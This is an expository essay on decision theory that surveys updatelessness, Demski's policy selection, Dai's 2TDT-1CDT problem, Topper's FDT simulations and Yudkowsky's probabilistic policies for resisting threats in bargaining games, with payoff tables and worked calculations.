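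In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Scott Garrabrant explains why being updateless about logical facts is harder than being updateless about observations. An agent that is updateless about observations can choose a simple policy at the start, such as paying if a coin lands heads, and its later selves can follow it without thinking. With logical facts, the later selves are smarter than the one that chose the policy. The early agent can't write out a response to every piece of mathematics they might discover, so it has to choose a complicated program for them to run without fully understanding what that program will do. Garrabrant compares this to other cases where a limited agent tries to direct a more powerful one, such as a human designing an AI.

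Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes a way to do it. His method uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements, and its prices become more reliable the longer it runs. Write Pₙ for the prices after n steps. The agent chooses a much smaller number f(n), such as the logarithm of n, and then proceeds as follows:

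1. Run the market for only f(n) steps.
2. Use those early prices to estimate the expected utility of each available policy, given that the agent adopts it.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, except for occasional random experiments.
4. Run the market for the full n steps, and give the resulting prices to the chosen policy, which picks an action.

In symbols, leaving out the experiments and some technical details, the chosen policy is the p that maximises

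E_f(n)[ U | policy = p ],

and the agent's action is p(Pₙ). The agent still uses everything it learns later, but only in the way that its earlier self decided.

In Drescher's problem, suppose the predictor can run the market for g(n) steps, where g(n) is less than n but considerably more than f(n). She can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy and respond to it. When the agent chooses its policy, it hasn't yet worked out what is in the boxes, so it can still treat her prediction as depending on its policy. It therefore chooses a policy of taking one box. Later it will have the computing power to find out what she did, but it will follow the policy and take one box anyway.

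The agent can even exploit a predictor who fills box B whenever she thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take one box. Demski notes that the agent could take one box with a probability only slightly above 95%. It would still get the million, and by taking both boxes almost 5% of the time it would gain nearly $50 more on average than by always taking one.

The same method could help in the demand game. Before the agent has calculated what the human wrote, it can compare always writing 5 with always giving the best reply. Suppose a fraction q of humans write 9 whatever the agent's policy is, and the rest foresee its policy and write the number that earns them the most. Always giving the best reply earns the agent $1 from everyone. Always writing 5 earns it $5 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than $1 if q is below 4/5. If almost everyone it meets knows only that it is a powerful predictor,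 q is close to 1 and the agent should keep writing 1.

### When to stop thinking

Demski calls his method "a dirty trick", mainly because it gives no guidance on choosing f. If the agent chooses its policy too early, its beliefs are too poor to choose well, but if it waits too long, it already knows the things it would have wanted to ignore.

He illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which a hard-to-compute mathematical fact replaces the coin. The agent pays if it can't compute the result within f(n) steps. It could choose a smaller f(n) to pay in easier cases as well, but it would then choose all its policies with worse beliefs.

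Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to respond. Demski answered that its initial beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Richard Ngo asked why the agent couldn't use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but also leave more decisions to a very early stage that knows little. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because the same updating that gives an agent enough information to choose sensibly can also give it too much. An agent can get the balance right only by luck, or by already knowing which information it wants, which would normally require the thinking it was trying to avoid.

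Even with a good choice of f, the method seems to fail on the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is, 10 for crossing a bridge safely, and 0 if the bridge blows up. A troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, so the agent should cross deliberately. But if the agent had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and crossing really would lead to 0. The agent can therefore prove that if there is a proof that crossing leads to 0, then crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays where it is. A smaller f(n) only postpones this. Demski says he hasn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, doubted that it works.

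The agent also cannot change its policy once it has chosen one. The policy may be sophisticated enough to compute what other policies would do and imitate them, but this is not guaranteed. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier decisions, and he doubts that his approach will lead to one.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, is more pessimistic about updatelessness in general. He accepts that updatelessness is exactly what an agent needs if it only wants to do as well as possible by its prior beliefs. But he expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can get stuck with a bad prior, and to fail to coordinate more often. He also doubts that superintelligences would automatically be updateless, or that updatelessness would greatly improve bargaining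 between them.

When two agents both choose their policies early, Demski expects the outcome to change dramatically if they use different versions of f, though he doesn't know how. In the demand game, an agent that chose its policy after 10 steps might demand $9 from one that chose after 1,000, if it expected the other to predict this demand before choosing. The other could avoid this by choosing after 5 steps, but it would then know even less about its opponent.

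## When it pays to field a causal agent against timeless ones

An agent can also commit itself by choosing its own decision procedure and showing others what it has chosen. Earlier in the 2009 discussion where he proposed his rule about simulation, Wei Dai described a game in which even someone who follows TDT does best by choosing CDT.

Omega hosts a game for three AI players. It built two of them, which run TDT and can't rewrite themselves. One wants only paperclips and the other only staples, so neither cares how the other does. A designer submits the third player, and the two fixed players read its program. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once, without telling either whom it faces:

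| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Player defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the designer submits a causal agent. It will defect, because defecting earns it 1 more whatever the opponent does. The fixed TDT players know this, but when one of them plays, it has an even chance of facing the other, which reasons exactly as it does. If it cooperates, it gets 5 against the other TDT player or 0 against the causal agent, an average of 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 against either opponent, because the other TDT player defects too. Both TDT players therefore cooperate, and the causal agent gets 6 whenever Omega picks it.

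If the designer submits a TDT agent instead, all three reason alike, cooperate and get 5. The designer does better with the causal agent, whichever theory the designer follows. The fixed players read the program after the designer submits it, so submitting it has the same consequences under CDT and TDT.

The submitted program is a commitment, much like throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. The fixed players can see that it will defect and that nothing they do will change this. Each cooperates for the sake of its own payoff, since the other fixed player's choice will match its own, and not because it is giving in to the commitment as the other driver does in Chicken. The causal agent profits because the fixed players can't tell when they are facing it.

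### Rewriting oneself before the game

Dai also considered an agent that has to play for itself. It starts out running TDT and can rewrite itself before the fixed players read its code. They can't rewrite themselves, so its decision to do so doesn't imply that they will too. It therefore turns itself into a program that defects, and gets 6 instead of 5. Dai concluded that TDT is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent following it would sometimes choose to stop following it.

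Yudkowsky replied that a timeless agent should never need to rewrite itself this way, since any reason to become a defector should also be a reason to defect. Dai answered that the point of rewriting was to look like an agent that had run CDT from the start. If a TDT agent just decides to defect, the fixed players, which run the same theory, also decide to defect, and everyone gets 1. If it runs a causal program instead, its defection has no bearing on what they do.

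### A population with a few causal agents

Dai later called the problem 2TDT-1CDT and restated it for a population. Suppose a share p of a large population runs TDT and the rest runs CDT. Everyone knows p, but nobody can tell who runs what. The agents meet in random pairs and play the same prisoner's dilemma once.

A TDT agent that cooperates expects 5p, because its fellow TDT agents cooperate too and the causal agents give it nothing. If it defects, so does everyone else, and it gets 1. TDT agents therefore cooperate as long as 5p is more than 1, or p is above 1/5. A causal agent then gets 6 from each TDT agent it meets and 1 from each causal agent, so it expects

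6p + (1 − p) = 1 + 5p.

| Share running TDT | TDT agent expects | CDT agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |

The causal agent always leads by 1 while the TDT agents cooperate. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 and raises its opponent's by 5. Both kinds of agent are equally likely to receive the 5, but only the TDT agents cooperate and so lose the 1.

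If agents copy whichever procedure earns more, the share running TDT falls. Once it is below 80%, even the causal agents earn less than the 5 that everyone would have earned if nobody had switched. When it is just above 20%, the causal agents earn about 2. Below 20%, the TDT agents defect as well and everyone gets 1. CDT then has no advantage, so the TDT agents don't die out.

The causal agents also lose their lead if others can recognise them. TDT agents would then defect against them and keep cooperating with each other. A causal agent would get 1 from everyone, while a TDT agent would expect 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p.

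A defector can do better than TDT agents that recognise it if players can't respond to each opponent separately. A forum contributor described a three-player game in which each player either gives 3 to each of the others or keeps 2 for itself. The players all know each other's programs. A TDT agent cooperates if at least one of the others runs TDT, since it gives up 2 and gets at least 3 back. Three TDT agents earn 6 each, but a defector grouped with two of them earns 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The two TDT agents know that it will defect, but they can't exclude it without also giving up what they get from each other. A population of TDT agents and defectors tends towards an even split, where both kinds earn 3.5 on average.

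### Whether the problem is fair

Yudkowsky said he could defend TDT by placing Dai's game outside the class of problems it was built for. The entrant's payoffs in the original game show why:

| Entrant | If it cooperates | If it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Runs TDT, like the fixed players | 5 | 1 |
| Acts the same whatever they do | 5 | 6 |

Two entrants that both defect can get different payoffs depending on why they defect. This makes the game unfair by the standard Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed, that only an agent's behaviour should affect the outcome.

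This defence excludes too much. Agents that follow a theory will sometimes meet a mix of agents that do and don't follow it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT works equally well in single-agent and multi-agent problems. TDT also wouldn't make up for its disadvantage if the two fixed players ran CDT instead. A TDT agent that met two causal agents would defect, as they would, and all three would get 1.

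### Whether the timeless players should retaliate

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if the fixed players defected whenever the designer submitted a causal agent. A causal entrant would then get 1 and a TDT entrant would get 5, so a designer who expected this would submit a TDT agent. Dai agreed that the game has at least two equilibria, only one of which involves submitting a causal agent, and asked how to choose between them.

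Retaliation is expensive. Once a causal agent is in the game, the fixed players expect 2.5 each from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they would need to be committed to retaliating for the designer to believe them. Suppose a fraction s of designers would respond to such a policy by submitting a TDT agent, and the rest would submit a causal agent anyway. The fixed players expect

5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s

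from the policy, compared with 2.5 if they always cooperate and every designer submits a causal agent. The policy is worth having if s is above 3/8.

Vladimir Slepnev pointed out that some causal agents have no designer who could respond. He imagined two universes full of TDT agents. Alice is born in one and runs TDT, while Bob is born in the other and runs CDT because of a random mutation. Both play many prisoner's dilemmas with neighbours who can't tell that Bob is different, and Bob has the happier life. A threat to defect could not have prevented the mutation, so s is 0 in his case.

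Dai tried to get the same result by changing the game. Omega would build the fixed players after receiving the designer's program, and would include the program in their initial beliefs without telling them about the designer. Yudkowsky replied that they might infer that a designer exists. He compared the causal entrant to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. If nobody chose the "D", the cardboard does come first in logical order, though it can't adapt to anything more complicated. But if someone chose it after working out how the TDT players would respond, it is doubtful whether the cardboard comes first.

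Another participant made a related objection to the agent that rewrites itself. Looking like an ordinary causal agent doesn't stop others from suspecting a disguise, and as more agents adopt the disguise, others have more reason to suspect every causal program. The participant therefore called such positions "a limited resource".

This is a good reason to expect that the trick won't work for everyone, but suspicion alone doesn't defeat it. When the fixed players read a causal program, they get 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, whether or not the program is a disguise. To deter others from trying the trick, they must be willing to lose 1.5 by defecting. Dai observed that a threat to punish disguised agents would not be very credible if everyone knew that Omega mostly invited agents that had always run CDT, which corresponds to a low value of s.

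If s is high, the outcome depends on who settles on a policy first. The fixed players could try to deter the agent from rewriting itself by threatening to defect if it does, and the agent could try to deter that threat by resolving to rewrite itself anyway. Dai asked who would win if both settled their policies at the same point in logical time, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had an answer.

### Designers who face the same choice

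A designer might not be the only one choosing. Suppose Omega invites two designers, adds both entrants to its two TDT players, and picks two of the four to play. The fixed players still cooperate, even if both entrants are causal, because they have one chance in three of meeting each other, and 5/3 is more than 1. These are the average payoffs for each designer's entrant when Omega picks it:

| | Second designer submits TDT | Second designer submits CDT |
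|---|---|---|
| First designer submits TDT | 5, 5 | 3.33, 6 |
| First designer submits CDT | 6, 3.33 | 4.33, 4.33 |

The choice of entrant is now a prisoner's dilemma too. Each designer does better by submitting a causal agent whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both submitted TDT agents. A designer who thinks causally submits a causal agent. A designer who takes into account a probability c that the other will make the same choice should submit a TDT agent when c is above 0.8.

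Yudkowsky thought that people who might build advanced AI could be in this position. Designers in distant parts of the universe may be considering the same argument, and if one concludes that building a causal agent is advantageous, many others probably will too. A small group whose members' choices are correlated only with each other could gain by defecting against a large one. But if every small group reasons this way, together they form one large correlated group. An agent can't escape such a group by making its choice depend on noise, because the others have the same reason to do that.

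He thought this gave designers a reason not to add new correlations between their AIs and other agents. But he called his understanding of these questions shaky and said he would never try most of it in real life.

### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated competition between FDT and CDT agents in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The simulation included FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect, with the defectors representing CDT.

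Unlike Dai's players, each agent gets a signal of its opponent's type before choosing. The signal is right 90% of the time, and each of the two possible errors has a probability of 5%. FDT agents use it to estimate what they are facing. When the three kinds are equally common, they cooperate after an "FDT" signal and defect after either of the others. Topper calculates these average payoffs for the first generation:

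| Agent | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| FDT | 6.8 |
| CDT (always defects) | 6.1 |
| Always cooperates | 3.1 |

He then ran the game with 10,000 agents for 750 generations, pairing them at random 100 times per generation. At the end of each generation, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with the odds favouring those that had earned more. Another 0.1% changed type at random. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and did well again in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

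With signals that were right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65%. This fits the payoffs, since an FDT agent loses 3 by cooperating and gains 6 if its opponent also cooperates, so it benefits on average only if the opponent is more likely than not to cooperate. Once the agents that always cooperate have died out and the other two kinds are equally common, a signal accuracy of about 64% is enough.

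Topper also ran the contest starting with nine CDT agents for every FDT agent. With mutation, FDT still won, though it took longer. Without mutation, the ratio stayed at about nine to one, and he reports that FDT agents began cooperating only when the two kinds were about equally common. That is hard to reconcile with his formula. If FDT agents make up a tenth of the population and signals are 90% accurate, an opponent with an "FDT" signal is an FDT agent two times in three. It will also read its own signal correctly nine times in ten, so it has a 60% chance of cooperating. FDT agents should therefore cooperate from the start. That run may have used different settings.

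He concludes from this that FDT never does worse than CDT in this environment, and that CDT can't invade a population of FDT agents. He reasons that FDT agents cooperate only if they expect more from cooperating than from defecting. But this compares an FDT agent's own options, whereas Dai's problem concerns what a causal agent would earn against the same opponents. Suppose there were no signals and a share q of the population followed FDT. With Topper's payoffs, the FDT agents would cooperate if q were above 1/2. They would then expect to earn 1 + 6q, and CDT agents would expect 4 + 6q.

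The simulation avoids this because Topper assumes that two FDT agents are sure to choose alike only if they receive the same signal. An FDT agent that gets a "defector" signal therefore defects, even when everyone in the population follows FDT and the agent knows the signal is wrong. He calls this behaviour peculiar and says a better model would remove it. The behaviour lowers the average payoff in an all-FDT population from 7 to 6.7, but it also leaves defectors few cooperators to exploit.

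Agents that chose a whole policy at once, as Dai's repaired version of UDT does, would avoid that loss if their majority were large enough. By ignoring the signals instead of defecting only after a "defector" signal, they would gain 0.15 on average against each other and lose 2.7 against a defector. They should therefore ignore the signals once they make up more than 18/19 (about 95%) of the population. A defector would then earn 3 more than they do, so a minority of about one in nineteen could survive.

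In a second simulation, 3,000 agents faced the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, with rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. FDT took over quickly, even when the population began entirely CDT and FDT agents appeared only by mutation. With a larger reward H and a smaller reward L, one-boxing earns more on average if the predictor's accuracy is above H/(2H − L), which is about 53% here. FDT quickly dominated three of six further runs with random rewards and accuracies.

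The third game asked everyone to guess two-thirds of the average guess, on a scale from 0 to 100. Topper's causal agents ignored the other causal agents when estimating the average. In a population divided equally between causal, FDT and random guessers, they guessed 23.68, while the FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two-thirds of the average. FDT ended up with about 78% of the population. Topper admits his causal agents are rather shallow. A CDT agent can predict that others with the same program will guess as it does, so this result is weak evidence about the theory.

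FDT's success in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on causal agents being unable to disguise themselves. Signals reveal every type equally often, and no agent can sacrifice payoff to change its signal. If causal agents could learn to imitate FDT agents, the signals would become less accurate and FDT agents would lose the advantage that depends on them.

### Dai's list of open problems

In 2023, Dai returned to the problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, listing it fourth among seven problems he had worked on or hoped others would solve. The list also includes commitment races in logical time, the general difficulty of game theory for updateless agents, and how humans, who can't read their own source code, could reason about logical correlations. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them and most were wide open.

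Dai thinks 2TDT-1CDT matters because a causal agent in a population of updateless ones would have good reason not to become more like them. A major argument for UDT had been that other agents would want to adopt it if they could. Causal agents do want to change if they expect to face Newcomb's problem, but not if they expect to meet many unsuspecting cooperators.

One commenter didn't consider this a serious problem for UDT, arguing that in game theory you always benefit when others think their choices are correlated with yours and you know they aren't, just as you benefit from being able to cheat when others think they can't. Another likewise thought that the causal agents won by tricking others about their code. Dai replied that they trick nobody, because everyone has accurate beliefs about how many causal agents the population contains.

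A third commenter suggested that the result depended on the size of the groups. If two groups each choose the strategy that is best for their own members, the larger one may cooperate while the smaller one defects and does better. With Dai's payoffs, a group cooperates if it makes up more than a fifth of the population. A group of 10% would defect and earn 5.5 while the other 90% earned 4.5, exactly as CDT and TDT agents do. But if the groups made up 40% and 60%, both would cooperate and everyone would get 5, whereas causal agents would defect even at 40%. Group size explains why a small minority can exploit a large majority, but not why causal agents still defect when there are many of them.

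Dai added that TDT agents don't care about each other the way members of a group might, and would exploit each other if they could do so without consequences. The commenter replied that the right theory might produce something like that concern. An agent that had just woken up and didn't yet know its own goals could commit to cooperating with every other agent that had ever been in that position.

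Someone else thought that the causal agent gained by being different, and that an updateless agent with slightly unusual code might do just as well. Dai hoped this was wrong, because if small differences in code stopped updateless agents from cooperating, they would rarely cooperate in practice, since few of them would have identical code.

The most detailed answer came from Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a theory of how learning agents bargain. Her agents start by demanding the best outcome they could get, then gradually lower their demands until some of them can guarantee what they are asking for by acting together. In Dai's three-player game, her agents all cooperate if they are identical. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, it may defect while they cooperate. A causal agent could therefore adopt her theory, with starting assumptions that make it lower its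 demands slowly enough, and be no worse off. But if all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect. Kosoy had first claimed that her agents always reach an efficient outcome, but she withdrew the claim while working through Dai's questions.

She didn't expect any theory to do best against every opponent. If two followers of an ideal theory played Chicken, they would have to treat each other alike, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. A rock that always goes straight would do better against either of them. Dai found this less puzzling than his own problem, because a rock is not a decision theory anyone might adopt.

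He found Kosoy's account of the three-player game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but said it would be unsatisfying if the choice of starting assumptions were arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective and that none is best in every universe. If she is right, an agent that adopts her theory still has to decide how stubborn to be, and two agents that both choose to be very stubborn can end up with less than two that give way sooner.

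## Policies that make commitments against you unprofitable

An agent can make commitments against it unprofitable by predictably refusing to yield, like the Countess who never pays. But if it ignored every commitment, it would miss useful bargains, so it has to decide which commitments to resist.

Yudkowsky's answer is to respond to offers but not to threats. *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a LessWrong question from May 2025, quotes his argument that a rational agent should always do at least as well as a rock, because behaving like a rock is easy. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept losses to punish particular decision procedures. An agent benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, whereas being able to respond to threats only gives others a reason to make them.

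His example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. Armstrong had written about a game like this in *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, where one of the Baron's tactics is to defect if the Countess cooperates and nuke her if she does anything else. Suppose the other payoffs are those of Dai's prisoner's dilemma, and the opponent reads the agent's program before choosing a strategy. The agent then gets:

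| Agent's program | Opponent who would trade cooperation for cooperation | Opponent who would threaten to nuke |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts offers, gives in to threats | 5 | 0 |
| Always defects, like a rock | 1 | 1 |
| Accepts offers, ignores threats | 5 | 1 |

The first program gets 0 against the threatener because it cooperates while the threatener defects. The threatener doesn't nuke the other two, since doing so would give it 101 less than mutual defection and wouldn't change what they do.

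### Telling threats from offers

The rule is useful only if the agent can tell threats from warnings. Game theorists often define a threat as an announcement that one will respond to some act in a way that hurts both sides. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat in this sense, as long as repossession is in its interest. An owner who ignored the bank's warning would lose the house without deterring anyone. *Credible Threats* (2025) notes that "threat" can mean a message, but can also mean a choice that would hurt another player. Agents that read each other's programs have to worry about the choice even if nobody sends a message.

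Three years after introducing the Baron and the Countess, Armstrong was still looking for a definition of blackmail in *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013). In a companion story, he tests a definition under which the Baron commits blackmail if he does something that is bad for him in itself, that makes sense only if it gets the Countess to do something that benefits him, and that she would prefer he couldn't do. This fits a threat to publish their letters unless she gives him a vase. But it also fits his plan to buy a winged sandal he has no use for, because she owns the matching one and will pay him an inflated price. It even fits setting a firm price, and an agent that treated every firm price as blackmail would find it hard to buy anything. In the story, the Baron vows to accept no less than 20 pieces of silver for a sandal that cost him 19.98, although he would still profit by selling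 it for 19.99.

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong compares each outcome with a default, and the difficulty is choosing that default. The extorter can let the default happen or make a threat. If threatened, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or backs down. Surrender has to be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat has to be worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default.

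*Semi open thread blackmail*, a forum discussion, includes the case of a seller who threatens to paint a car green when the customer wants it black. Suppose that black is worth $1,000 more than green to the customer, and that the seller wants an extra $600 for black. The customer's gains and losses depend on which colour counts as the default:

| | Default is black at no extra charge | Default is green |
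|---|---|---|
| Customer pays and gets black | −$600 | $400 |
| Customer refuses and gets green | −$1,000 | $0 |
| The seller's demand is | A threat | An offer |

Paying is $400 better than refusing in both columns. An agent that accepts offers and ignores threats will pay if it thinks of green as the default but refuse if it thinks of black as the default, even though the car, the paint and the price are the same.

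One participant suggested asking whether the seller would still paint the car green if the customer were a rock. If he wouldn't, it's blackmail. This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning about nukes, but someone replied that defining the rock is much like defining the status quo. If the customer doesn't respond, the seller will presumably do whatever he usually does, so a seller who paints every car green passes the test. He might have adopted that practice just to charge extra for black.

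Another suggestion on the forum was to define the default as what the other party would do if it didn't think extortion or trade was possible. This would catch the seller who paints his cars green only so that he can charge for black. But the customer would have to know why he paints them green, and the seller has an incentive to say that he likes green.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

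Yudkowsky has also proposed a policy that requires an estimate of what is fair but not a sharp line between threats and offers. He developed it for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) says that causal and evidential responders both accept $1 once they have seen the offer. An updateless responder gets $9 from a causal proposer that can simulate it, because it adopts a policy of refusing anything less and the proposer finds this out. If both players follow logical decision theory, his umbrella term for TDT, UDT and their relatives, each wants to commit before the other. He says that nobody has formally derived a solution to this problem, so the policy he offers is an informal suggestion for how such agents might behave.

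Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair. If she accepts everything, a proposer who can predict her will offer $1. If she refuses everything below $5, he will offer $5, but they will both get nothing if he honestly believes that her fair share is $4.99. Yudkowsky's responder therefore accepts an unfair offer some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making it. A proposer who offers x keeps 10 − x if she accepts. If she accepts with probability p, he expects p × (10 − x), which is less than 5 as long as

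p < 5/(10 − x).

*Probabilistic Negotiation* restates the version in Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, where children learn the policy as a way of handling honest disagreements about fairness, and not as a form of retaliation. The next table gives the limit on p for each offer and compares it with how often people accepted such offers in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites:

| Offer | Accept with probability just under | Responder then expects about | People accepted | Proposer's average gain from people |
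|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% (accept always) | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 5/8 (62.5%) | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

To keep the probabilities just under the limit, Yudkowsky suggests raising 5/(10 − x) to the power 1.01. The proposer then expects about $4.99 from offering $4 and $4.97 from offering $1. He loses slightly more the less he offers, but an honest mistake costs him only a few cents.

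The same method works in other contests. Let G be what the opponent gains if the agent yields, L what the opponent loses if it doesn't, and F what the opponent would get from a fair outcome. The agent should yield with a probability just below

(F + L)/(G + L).

In Chicken, the drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 0 on average. If one driver instead throws away her steering wheel, she gets 1 if the other driver swerves and −10 if he doesn't. He should therefore swerve slightly less than 10/11 of the time, so that she expects less than the 0 she would get from the coin toss. The Countess's refusal rate of one in eleven comes from the same calculation. If the first driver throws away her wheel anyway, the second expects about −1.8, compared with −1 if he always swerved.

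People reject low offers much more often than the formula requires. Yudkowsky thinks this may make sense if some responders, whom he calls doves, are too accommodating. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with probability 70%, so the proposer expects $4.90 from them, while doves accept it with probability 90%, so the proposer expects $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is a dove, offering $3 earns the proposer more on average than the $5 from an even split.

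The problem is worse if doves accept everything. Suppose a share y of responders accept any offer, the proposer can't tell who they are, and the others accept $1 with probability r. Offering $1 earns him 9 × (y + (1 − y)r), which is less than 5 only if

r < (5/9 − y)/(1 − y).

If a tenth of responders are doves, the others have to lower their acceptance rate from 56% to about 51% to deter the proposer. If more than 5/9 are doves, the others can't deter him even by refusing every time. With the exponent of 1.01, the proposer loses so little by offering $1 that the offer would become profitable even if only 1% of responders were doves.

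### Why five

The same arithmetic works for any share the responder considers fair. A responder who thinks she deserves $9 could accept lower offers with probability just under 1/(10 − x), and a proposer who could predict this and only wanted the most money would offer her $9. Yudkowsky's proposer instead limits her to an average of at most $5, for example by offering $5, or by offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. She therefore gains nothing by claiming a larger share than others consider fair, as long as they also use this policy.

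Yudkowsky suggests $5 because it is the Shapley value, which divides a joint gain according to what each player contributes on average. He admits this notion of fairness may look arbitrary, but thinks agents can coordinate on it once they expect each other to. The argument is more convincing for splitting $10 that nobody has earned than for a trade in which the two sides value different things and may measure their gains differently.

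The policy also wastes money whenever agents disagree about what is fair. Yudkowsky proposed it in response to Armstrong's proof that any bargaining solution that gives agents no reason to lie about their preferences must sometimes be wasteful.

But if a threat is a commitment to do something that hurts both sides, refusing $4 looks like a threat. LessWrong users were still discussing this in July 2026. One defence is that the responder wants no more than a fair share. This takes fairness as the baseline, so a proposer with a different idea of fairness will see the refusal as the threat. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests that people who refuse $4 with 17% probability can be seen as building a reputation for following a systematic theory. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a reputation for useful irrationality, since someone throwing a tantrum might as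 easily demand $9 as $5.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a similar policy that a risk analyst used at work. He told his boss that he would certainly stay at the company if he got the top performance rating, but that the chance would fall to 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The analyst had offered to make it verifiable, but they didn't think this was necessary. A less trusting opponent would want to check the roll, because an agent that claims to randomise can instead accept whenever accepting is better.

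### Opponents that nobody can deter

Suppose the proposer will offer $1 whatever the responder does. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/9, she expects about $0.56, whereas she would get $1 by always accepting.

The policy can still be worth having if she meets enough proposers who respond to it. Suppose a share b of proposers always offer $1, and the rest predict her policy and make the offer that is best for them. Always accepting earns her $1 from everyone. Refusing everything below $5 earns 5(1 − b) on average, which is more than $1 if b is below 80%. Randomising earns about 5(1 − b) + 0.56b, which is more than $1 if b is below 90%.

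The formula for how often the victim should yield takes account of the extortionist's losses but not hers, so higher stakes for her can make the policy much less attractive. Suppose an extortionist demands 10 and would lose only 1 by carrying out a threat that costs the victim 1,000. If the fair outcome is that he gets nothing, she should yield less than 1/11 of the time, so she loses about 910 on average whenever he threatens her anyway. If she always yielded, every extortionist would threaten her and she would lose 10 each time. The policy is better only if no more than about 1.1% of the extortionists she meets would threaten her despite it.

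A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined a proposer who says he locked in an offer of 20% before learning who the responder would be. With $10 to divide, the responder could get $2 by ignoring her policy and accepting, or about $1.25 on average by following it. If he chose his offer in the hope that people would accept it, the announcement shouldn't change what she does, because if she makes an exception for proposers who commit early, they will all do so.

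These policies don't apply to natural obstacles. Yudkowsky says nobody should refuse the "offer" of a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. But if a proposer meets a robot that rejects everything below $9, and thinks someone designed it to do that, he should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%. If unfair demands worked for simple programs, agents that can rewrite themselves would become simple programs.

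Forum users have disagreed about how widely to apply such a policy. One argued that an agent should respond to a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly as it would to a threatening person, because people will then throw fewer stones at it. Another pointed out that a driver should surely swerve if a boulder rolls towards her, and that opponents therefore have a reason to make themselves look like boulders. The first replied that the agent should swerve for a boulder unless someone made it, or turned into it, expecting others to swerve. A third noted that companies already use this tactic when they have customers negotiate with service staff who have no authority to agree to anything.

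It makes sense to distinguish natural rocks from deliberate ones, because yielding to a landslide doesn't cause more landslides. But an agent that yields to natural rocks also rewards deliberate rocks that pass as natural. Suppose a responder accepts $1 from any proposer she thinks is a natural rock, and a deliberate rock can pass as natural with probability s. The calculation is the same as for doves, with s in place of y. To keep becoming a rock unprofitable, she can accept from the rocks she recognises as deliberate only about 51% of the time if s is 10%, and about 37% if s is 30%. Once s is above 5/9, becoming a rock pays even if she always refuses the ones she recognises, unless becoming a rock has other costs. She would then do better to treat all rocks alike, even though she will sometimes refuse a natural one for no benefit.

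Knowing that an opponent deliberately made himself unable to back down doesn't always help the responder. He might have done it because most people yield, and would have done it whatever her policy was. In that case, her refusal deters nobody unless enough others refuse too.

*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* raises a further problem with Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that nobody has a reason to nuke a rock. The questioner says he has one, because nuking the occasional rock shows his other victims that turning into a rock won't protect them, so they will keep surrendering. He says this makes him a rock as well, one that always plays Hawk, and asks whether a rational agent would really let both of them be destroyed instead of cooperating.

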